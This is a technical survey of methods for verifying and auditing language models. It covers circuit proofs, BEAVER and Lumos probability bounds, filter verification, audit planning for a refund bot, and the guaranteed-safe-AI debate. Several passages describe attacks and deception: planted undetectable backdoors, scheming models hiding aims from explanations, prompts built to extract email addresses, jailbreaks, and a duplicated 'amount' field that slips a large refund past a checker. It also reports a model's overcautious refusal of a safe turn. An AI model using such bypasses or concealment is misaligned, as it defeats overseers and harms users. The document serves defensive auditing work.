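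In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined two common stand-ins for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features, and a transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer. Auditors who read these features are studying the stand-in rather than the model. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features unchanged. Some of this change reflected a change in the model, since GPT-2's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of such paraphrases.

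Ladner and Althoff bounded how far a stand-in can differ from the model by combining the two into one network that outputs their difference, then running a verifier on it. The bound was larger in later layers of GPT-2. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds reduced the certified difference by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest.

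Each bound holds for every point in a set built around activations recorded from sample paraphrases. Nobody has proved that all other paraphrases produce activations inside that set. Chaining the bounds across layers would require each layer's set to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but the set at layer 6 was about five times too small.

### Proving that a circuit is enough

A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour without the rest. Researchers usually look for one by removing components and checking that the output barely changes on sample inputs. In the two-input network, the first ReLU alone gives the right output whenever x2 is at least x1, because the second ReLU is then off. An analyst who tested only such inputs would discard the second ReLU. But at (1, -1) the remaining circuit outputs 0, while the network outputs 2.

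Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample check with a proof. They place the circuit and the full network side by side with the same input, then ask α,β-CROWN whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. A component goes only if the verifier proves that they can't. The table compares the two approaches on small image networks, using 100 circuits for each dataset. "Reliable" means that the circuit stayed within the tolerance throughout a small region around its images:

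| Dataset | Size, sampling | Size, proof | Reliable, sampling | Reliable, proof | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and in image filters for the others. Sampling usually missed only one to three components, but that was enough to make most of the circuits it found unreliable. The proofs cover only the chosen regions and assume that removed components output zero. A stricter check lets those components take any values they could have over a region of inputs. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by setting removed components to zero passed that check.

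A proved circuit may still be larger than necessary. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a search that removes one at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues proved that such a search leaves no unnecessary components if adding components can never break a valid circuit, and gave conditions under which this holds.

### BlockCert's copies of Transformer blocks

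*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applies replacement to whole language models. It represents each Transformer block as a surrogate that a small program can run, and it produces a certificate containing the measured errors and cryptographic hashes of the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurements.

In the experiments, however, the surrogates were copies of the original weights, so they were no smaller or simpler than the blocks they replaced. The errors came only from numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. Replacing every block in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, barely changed its perplexity on ten test prompts. This shows that the copying works, but gives little evidence about whether a simpler surrogate would work.

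Here, "certified" means only that a block's output error is at most 0.01 on at least 94% of the tested tokens, and that tokens whose loss barely changes account for at least 90% of the model's original loss. One GPT-2 certificate used two prompts.

What Andric proved for all inputs is a theorem about combining errors, checked with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose each surrogate differs from its block by at most ε_i on every input, and each block or surrogate amplifies a difference by at most L_i. Then

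final error ≤ sum over all blocks of (ε_i × the L of every later block).

For real models, Andric measured the ε_i on prompts instead of proving them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for other text. Even with proven values, the bound would be too loose to be useful. For five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks, the calculated L values lie between about 160,000 and 600,000. Multiplying the four that follow block 0 gives about 3 × 10^21, so an error of 0.002 in that block could in theory grow to 6 × 10^18, while the largest error measured anywhere in the model was 2.13. When Andric deliberately changed block 15 in a separate test, the difference grew only about tenfold by the end of the model.

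An auditor should therefore treat such a certificate as a reproducible record of tests.

### Turning a Transformer into an automaton

Verification tools for finite automata are much older than those for networks. A weighted automaton has a matrix for each token, and it computes the output for a string by multiplying a starting vector by the matrices for the string's tokens and then by a final vector. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use such an automaton to approximate a Transformer that has one attention layer.

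They first rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. It keeps a running total D of the exponentiated scores and a running average A of the values. A new token with score s and value v updates them as follows:

new D = D + exp(s)
new A = (D·A + exp(s)·v) / (new D).

After the last token, A is the attention output. The published construction then mistakenly divides by the total a second time, and omitting that division fixes the error. The scores also depend on the last token's query, so the calculation can't start until the last token is available. Neither problem affects the next step, which uses only the Transformer's outputs.

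One way to replace a Transformer with an automaton starts with a table that has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the Transformer's output for the two parts joined together. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states reproduces the outputs exactly for every string up to that length. The error of a smaller automaton depends on how well a lower-rank table approximates the full one.

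Unlike BlockCert's measurements, this result covers all strings within the length limit. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only three, the table has more than 10^14 rows. The theorem also does not guarantee that a small automaton will be accurate. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real Transformer, and they regard the exponential growth as a basic obstacle for this approach.

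### Estimates in place of proofs

If proofs fail because they must assume that unexplained errors combine in the worst way, one response is to estimate how the errors typically combine. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a framework for such estimates in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument starts by assuming that quantities are unrelated, and the estimate changes when someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can reach a wrong conclusion even if every step follows the rules.

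Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-input network are independent and spread evenly between -1 and 1. The chance that y1 exceeds 1.5 is 1/32, and the chance that x1 exceeds 0.5 is 1/4. If we presume these two events are independent, we estimate the chance of both as 1/128. But y1 = x1 + x2 can exceed 1.5 only if x1 exceeds 0.5, so the true chance is 1/32, four times the estimate. Adding this connection to the argument corrects the estimate.

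The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has made this its main line of research. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton writes that the aim is to understand a network well enough to verify that it won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using a mathematical explanation instead of a verbal one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* adds that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm will read it. ARC therefore no longer requires the description to be small.

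Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* describes a more concrete goal that ARC adopted in 2025, which is to learn more about a network's outputs from its structure than random sampling can show. Sampling is a natural baseline because it is simple and works on any network, but it reveals little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. ARC conjectures that a method based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

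The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method that estimates such a network's average output on random inputs without running the network. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in experiments. ARC calls this part of the "base case" of an argument that would later have to cover training. Auditors work with trained models, so the result doesn't yet apply to audits. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on rare outputs, in which methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling, but methods that steered the sampling towards the rare output did better still.

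One objection is that the presumption of independence is least reliable in the cases where an auditor most needs it. A model with a hidden trigger contains the kind of connection that an incomplete argument would leave out, so the estimated risk would be too low. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related difficulty that a search for explanations will favour those that account for the model's performance. An explanation also has to account for scheming, in which a model conceals its aims, even when scheming doesn't affect performance.

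A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* doubted the scale of the agenda's ambition, preferring work that tests and improves the assumptions behind existing interpretability methods to a search for a universal theory. The reply called this probably the best critique the agenda had received. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a vocal critic who had spent about three months at ARC partly withdrew their earlier criticism.

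An auditor can check a heuristic estimate against sampling for events common enough to count. Agreement on these events is encouraging, but the estimate could still be wrong for rarer events, which may depend on connections that don't show up in the common ones.

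## Bounding what a language model generates

A verifier that works through a language model's weights has to relax every attention layer, and its bounds soon become too loose to use. An auditor can avoid this by analysing the model's answers instead. For any prompt, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the token that ends it. The auditor can bound the chance of a bad answer using only these token probabilities or sampled answers. Because the network runs exactly as it would in use, a larger model needs more computation per run but doesn't make the bounds looser.

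### A tree of possible answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt satisfies a constraint. The user supplies the constraint as a program that reads a finished answer and accepts or rejects it.

It does this with a tree of partial answers that starts from the empty text and grows by one token per branch. At each step, BEAVER picks the likeliest text it hasn't dealt with yet. If the text is a finished answer, the user's program checks it. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens, and adds a branch for each. At any moment,

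lower bound = total probability of the satisfying answers found so far
upper bound = 1 - total probability of the violating answers found so far.

Suppose finished answers that satisfy the constraint have a total probability of 0.7, finished answers that violate it have 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored. The probability that the model's answer satisfies the constraint is then between 0.7 and 0.8, because the unexplored answers might all violate it or all satisfy it. If further exploration splits the 0.1 into 0.06 satisfying, 0.03 violating and 0.01 still unexplored, the bounds tighten to 0.76 and 0.77. The bounds are sound at every step, so the auditor can stop at any time.

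Wadhwa and colleagues work through a small example in which a user asks for a command that lists files, and the constraint forbids "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" and the name of the password file. The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12. After eight runs, the lower and upper bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. An answer that contains "rm" breaks the constraint whatever follows, so BEAVER can reject the branch as soon as "rm" appears. Rejecting "rm" and "chmod" early saves three of the eight runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

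The user sets a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unexplored text has a probability above it. BEAVER expands the most likely text first, which reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible runs. A longer text is never more probable than its beginning, so every verifier that grows such a tree must expand all the unfinished texts above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands no others. Vocabularies can contain about 150,000 tokens, so in practice BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step and counts the probability of the discarded tokens as unexplored.

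### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- For privacy, an answer must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails.
- For code, the model completes a C or C++ program, and pattern-matching rules look for insecure lines.
- For toxicity, the model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result.

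Each task had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to encourage violations. A prompt is "risky" if the chance of satisfying the constraint is provably below 90%, "safe" if it is provably at least 90%, and "open" if the bounds don't settle the matter:

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
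| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verifying a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, and handling 32 prompts at once kept a whole task under 25 minutes. The prompts were adversarial, so the high numbers of risky ones don't describe ordinary use.

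The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the model runs. But the researchers required certainty from both methods. If an auditor accepts 95% confidence and 10 of 20 sampled answers violate the constraint, the interval for the chance of satisfying it is 27% to 73%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Sampling twenty answers of 32 tokens takes 640 runs, not many more than the 538 that BEAVER averaged per toxicity prompt. So for prompts whose answers often violate the constraint, BEAVER's main advantage is certainty rather than fewer runs.

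Even this certainty is limited in practice, because the probabilities the software reports vary slightly from run to run. Two identical runs on Qwen3-4B put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories.

The way a product samples tokens matters much more. The main results use temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many products use a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, and exclude unlikely ones. With one such setting, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and almost all of them became safe. An auditor should verify the settings the product uses.

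### Why long answers leave the bounds wide

The experiments limited answers to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for code and toxicity, and the guarantee does not cover anything after the limit. Longer answers are difficult to bound because the probability is spread over too many of them. If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.034 after 32 tokens, drops below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66, and is about 10^-23 after 500. BEAVER would have to examine an enormous number of such answers before their total probability became noticeable.

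A model can also phrase the same free-form answer in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, by fixing a sampled piece of reasoning and bounding only the answer that followed. On the toxicity task, 301 of one model's 500 pieces of reasoning contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as safe for only one of these 301, because each phrasing of a refusal was too improbable to explore.

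Reducing the tolerance tightens the bounds slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.247 to 0.153 but took more than five times as many runs. Violations near the start of an answer are easier to handle, because rejecting one beginning also rules out every continuation of it. BEAVER may therefore prove that a long answer is risky even when it cannot prove one safe.

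### Certificates over many prompts

A language model in a product receives many different prompts, so an auditor may want to know how often it fails across them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A Lumos program assembles a random prompt, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a judge that the user has chosen. It repeats this with independent prompts and calculates a confidence interval for the rate of acceptable answers. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

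In one test, Lumos generated simulated road scenes and questioned two models that read images as well as text. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 78% to 88% of scenes in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Each of these 95% confidence intervals came from 200 scenes. The judge compared each answer with the simulated scene, where a right turn was always possible. In the failure that Chaudhary and colleagues show, Qwen2-VL gave an overcautious answer, advising against the turn because visibility was poor. The other model, Llava, answered that the road was clear when there was a barrier directly ahead. The intervals measure how often a model disagrees with the judge, so an auditor has to read some of the failures to find out how dangerous they are.

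Lumos can also use BEAVER to examine each sampled prompt. The researchers wrote ten programs that tried to extract private email addresses and ran each on 50 prompts. For Qwen3-4B, the bounds put the average chance of a leak between 24% and 48%, although the 95% confidence applies to each program separately, not to the average. When they sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, they estimated the chance of a leak at 1% to 6%. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which don't cover everything the model could generate.

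### Bounds on rare failures

BEAVER explores likely answers first, so it may take a very long time to reach a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree directly for harmful answers. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and use the difference to guess which partial answers are turning harmful. A bad guess wastes time, but the lower bound remains sound because it adds up only the probabilities of answers that a safety check has rejected.

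In one experiment, researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and generated 1,000 tokens with each method. Ordinary sampling found no violation, so its 95% interval for the chance of harm ran from 0 to 5.2%. The search proved that the chance was at least 0.0000004. This shows that the model can fail, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19.

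The safety check was a list of three phrases. In another experiment, about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the check searched for the names of three tools. It therefore rejected an answer that called such hacking illegal and then named a common networking package.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this search and compared it with BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt. The search certified 51 as risky, while BEAVER certified 92. But a risky prompt fails more than 10% of the time, so the test is little evidence of how well the search finds the rare failures it was designed for.

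The methods guarantee different things:

| Result | Prompts covered | Strength | Who decides what is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, both bounds | One | Certain, for the reported probabilities | A fixed program, such as code rules or a toxicity classifier |
| Lumos | A stated distribution | Chosen confidence level, here 95% | An external judge chosen by the user |
| Nazeri and colleagues, lower bound on harm | One | Certain | A safety check, here usually a word list |
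| Nazeri and colleagues, upper bound on harm | One | Chosen confidence level, here 95% | The same safety check |

If an estimate is enough, the auditor can sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates one by altering the model's activations as it runs. The auditor weights each harmful answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The estimate can be far too low if the original model has a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces.

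### How many clean samples does "one in a million" take?

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 - p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

(1 - 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,995,731.

The auditor therefore needs about three million samples with no failures. The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use reserves half of the permitted 5% error for the lower end, which raises the number to about 3.7 million. If one failure occurs, even the one-sided bound requires about 4.7 million samples in total. At 500 tokens per answer, three million answers come to 1.5 billion tokens.

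Over three million answers, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to review. If the judge also misses half of the real failures, detecting none in three million answers shows only that the failure rate is below two in a million.

### Verifying a filter's last layer

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026) proves properties of the last step of a guardrail classifier, the kind of filter that screens messages to a language model. The earlier layers turn a message into a list of numbers x, and the last layer computes

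score = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Because σ always rises and the rest is a single weighted sum, interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in a box of possible x values, and does so very quickly.

The researchers trained filters based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the filters' representations of 10,000 toxic messages. Every arrangement of boxes failed the check because some of the messages used to draw them scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold, and a box that contains such a message can't pass. These failures are real, but the auditor could have found them by running the filter on the same messages.

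They also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the representations and calculated how much of each fitted distribution lies above the threshold. This is the "certified share" in the table. The balanced threshold trades missed messages against false alarms, while the low threshold catches all 100 toxic messages in a test set. The counts of harmless messages follow from the published precision and recall:

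| Filter | Certified share, balanced | Toxic caught, balanced | Harmless blocked, balanced | Certified share, low | Harmless blocked, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |

The certified share describes the fitted distribution, so a share of 80% doesn't mean that the filter catches 80% of real toxic messages. The test results suggest that the fit is poor, since the Llama filter caught every toxic test message but has a lower certified share than the GPT-2 filter, which missed 15. The BERT filter has a perfect certified share at the low threshold, but it then blocks more than half of the harmless messages.

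The proof starts from the representation, so it doesn't show where the earlier layers would place a new or reworded message. As with sentence embeddings, an auditor can't turn a failing point back into text. The experiments covered only toxicity, so they offer no assurance about other kinds of harm.

### When an adversary chooses the prompt

A bound over a distribution of prompts is a bound on an average. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x under the distribution, and p(x) the chance that the model fails on it. If the average failure rate is at most r, then for any single prompt the auditor knows only that

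p(x) ≤ r / D(x).

If r is one in a million, the model could still fail every time on a prompt that makes up one millionth of the distribution. An attacker who found such a prompt would succeed every time they sent it. For a prompt x that the distribution never produces, D(x) is zero and the bound gives no information.

Adding known attacks to the distribution helps only against similar attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues built their code prompts from 32 requests, nine invented personas and 32 extra instructions. They concluded from 300 of these prompts, with 95% confidence, that at least 46% of the whole set was risky for Llama-3.3-70B. This bound does not cover jailbreaks that use a different trick, because they are outside the set.

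BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt don't depend on a distribution, but changing one word creates a new prompt that needs its own bounds. A "safe" prompt in BEAVER's experiments may still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, so an attacker who submits it ten times independently has up to a 65% chance of getting at least one.

A guarantee against an attacker has to hold for every prompt the attacker could send. There are far too many prompts to run one by one, so a proof would again need to propagate bounds through the model's weights.

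## Planning the audit of a frontier model

No available method can prove that a frontier model behaves well on every prompt. An auditor can still prove some claims about the product built around the model, put statistical bounds on others, and test the rest. The choice of method depends on the claim and on what the developer lets the auditor see.

### What auditors examine in 2026

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. Developers who give assessors more access do so through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public. These developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is one of the main assessment methods.

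Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at Level 4. They also want audits to cover information security and models that a company uses internally, since a model can cause harm without being released.

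Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer whose models all stay below that compute threshold has no audit duty, however capable the models are. Annual audits begin in January 2028. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. Advocates had wanted audits in California's and New York's laws too, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither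 law kept the requirement.

Before releasing a new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. Many developers already publish a document called a system card with a model, and this can serve as the report if it contains the required items. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, assess internal controls and explain each deviation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that the audit tests whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The audit's value therefore depends on how the framework is worded.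 An auditor can check a promise that a filter will miss at most 1% of a stated set of requests, with 95% confidence, but can hardly check a promise to "apply appropriate filters".

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with only the ordinary interface can sample answers, calculate confidence intervals and use gradient-free methods to search for failures. Chaudhary and colleagues report that major companies have adopted statistical certification to evaluate their models. But the auditor can't confirm through this interface which model is answering.

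If the interface also returns token probabilities, the auditor can use BEAVER to bound the chance of a violation on a single prompt. The bounds are still sound, but wider, if the interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. With access to activations, the auditor can use probes. With access to the weights, the auditor can run gradient searches, compute bounds on individual components and compare the weights with the deployed file.

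Even the weights may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviours in some models that no efficient method can find. An auditor who suspects tampering therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend access that includes training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

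### A planning procedure

1. **State the claim.** Write a sentence that could turn out to be false, and name the inputs it covers. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. "No refund above $200 leaves without a person's approval" can be checked.
2. **Ask whether it can be written as a specification.** If deciding what counts as a failure takes judgement, name the judge and plan to measure its errors. Formal-methods specialists may not be the right people to choose the claim. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the question of which guarantees an application needs to researchers who study how people interact with AI.
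3. **Find the smallest component that carries the claim.** This is the smallest part that can guarantee the claim whatever the rest of the system does. Then check that nothing can bypass it. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one component in isolation as if it settled the risk of the whole system.
4. **Match the method to the access.** If the access doesn't support the strongest suitable method, either ask for more or weaken the claim.
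5. **Record in advance what a failed or inconclusive check will mean.** Otherwise a developer can explain away a bad result after seeing it. For example, the plan might say that a counterexample blocks release, and that a timeout leads to sampling and a weaker claim.

| Audit question | Access needed | Method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a forbidden action get past the code that checks actions? | Source code | Program verification | Proof for every input, if there is no other route |
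| Does a small classifier keep its label under given changes? | Classifier's weights | Bound propagation, branch and bound | Proof for the chosen sets of inputs |
| How likely is a violation on this prompt? | Token probabilities | BEAVER | Certain bounds, often wide for long answers |
| How often does the model fail on this kind of prompt? | Interface | Independent samples and a judge | Confidence interval for a stated distribution |
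| Can an attacker cause a failure? | Interface, preferably weights | Directed search | Conclusive if it finds a failure, weak if it doesn't |
| Does the model represent a statement as false? | Activations | Probe checked against human labels | Measured accuracy on similar inputs |
| Did a repair damage other behaviour? | Both versions of the model | The same tests on each | Limited to the inputs tested |
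| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Records and staff | Document review and interviews | Depends on how complete and honest they are |

### A worked plan

Suppose a shop uses a frontier model to answer customers and pay refunds. An input filter screens each message. The model then writes a free-text answer and, to pay a refund, a tool call such as `{"amount": 40, "account": "A17"}`. A format checker, an ordinary program, reads the call before the payment system acts on it. The auditor has the checker's source code and the filter's weights, and can query the model through its interface.

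**The format checker.** The claim is that no single refund exceeds $200 or goes to anyone else's account. As a specification:

for every text s, accept(s) implies amount(s) ≤ 200 and account(s) = the customer's account.

The language model doesn't appear in this formula. The text s can be anything, including whatever a manipulated model might write, so a proof about the checker holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

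The payment system has to read the text the same way the checker does. If a call contains "amount" twice, first as 40 and then as 4,000, a checker that reads the first value will accept the call, and a payment system that reads the last value will then pay $4,000. The developer can prevent this by having the checker pass on the values it read instead of the original text. The auditor also has to confirm that no other software can send payments.

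Even if the proof succeeds, the specification allows fifty refunds of $200. A daily limit needs a second specification and a checker that keeps a running total. Meeting both specifications doesn't show that a customer deserved a refund, so the auditor can sample conversations to estimate how often the model decides correctly. If the proof fails and the verifier finds a call that the checker wrongly accepts, the developer must fix the code before launch.

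The auditor tests the claim that the input filter blocks attempts to obtain another customer's data. People can recognise such attempts, but no formula covers every wording, so the auditor aims for a statistical bound on the filter's miss rate. If the filter misses 12 of 3,000 attempts drawn independently from a stated distribution, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate on that distribution is below about 0.65%. The auditor also measures how many harmless messages the filter blocks.

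The model itself may refuse some requests that the filter misses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that engineers can multiply the failure rates of safeguards that fail independently. If the filter misses at most 0.65% of the attempts and the model alone complies with at most 2%, multiplying gives a combined rate of at most 0.013%. But wording that hides a request's purpose from the filter may also hide it from the model. Without evidence of independence, the auditor can claim only the smaller of the two rates, 0.65%. Running the whole system on the same messages measures the combined rate directly.

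These figures don't put an upper limit on how often an attacker can succeed by searching for wording that works, so the auditor should also run a directed search and report any successful attack separately from the rate.

For the free-text answers, the claim is that they don't mislead customers about the returns policy. Whether an answer misleads someone depends on the conversation, so the auditor needs a way to sample whole conversations and a judge to assess the answers. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a suitable sampling method, which links related questions in a graph and uses random paths through the graph as conversations.

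Suppose the auditor samples 2,000 conversations and a judge model flags 30. People confirm that 20 of these are misleading. They also read 300 of the 1,970 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find one more. The best estimate for the whole sample is

20 + 1,970 × (1/300) ≈ 27 misleading conversations, or 1.3%.

With 95% confidence, at most about 1.57% of the unflagged conversations are misleading. That would add 31 misleading conversations, bringing the total to 51, or about 2.5% of the sample. Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow this range. For customers who deliberately try to get a misleading answer, the audit can only rely on testing.

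Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding list its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. In this plan, the proof about the checker remains valid after an update to the language model, but not after a change in how the payment system reads calls. The filter's bound expires if the filter or the mix of messages changes, and the estimate for free text expires when the developer changes the model or its instructions.

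### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want advanced AI systems to come with guarantees built from a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier, which may give a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Singh and Chawla make a related case in their 2025 position paper, *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*. Singh's keynote abstract for PLDI 2026, a programming-languages conference, describes work on certifying models, making their outputs satisfy specifications, and building agents that provably obey constraints. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such methods won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

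Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because testing can miss failures. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dickson replies that engineers have only ever had estimates, rather than guarantees, for machines in the physical world. For example, formal verification covered the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

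Part of this disagreement comes from a misreading. Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objects that a specification can refer to the probability of harm, and the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues does allow probabilistic bounds.

**Can anyone model the world well enough?** Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least

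(1 - ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to justify ε with evidence from outside the proof.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic, replied that it was "risible" to claim that such approximations could be both sound and informative. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct such a model for human psychology. Ammann's answer works for a boiler because engineers understand its physics. But a model of a conversation broad enough to include every possible human reaction would probably be too loose to prove anything useful.

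Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because checking even simplified forms of meaning is NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not settle the question, since verifiers solve many instances of ReLU network verification, which is also NP-complete.

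DNA synthesis shows how much the choice of specification matters. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating the entire human body, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safety paper, replied that a synthesis machine could instead accept only sequences on an approved list. An engineer can state and verify this rule, as they can for the refund checker. But a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would not check that decision.

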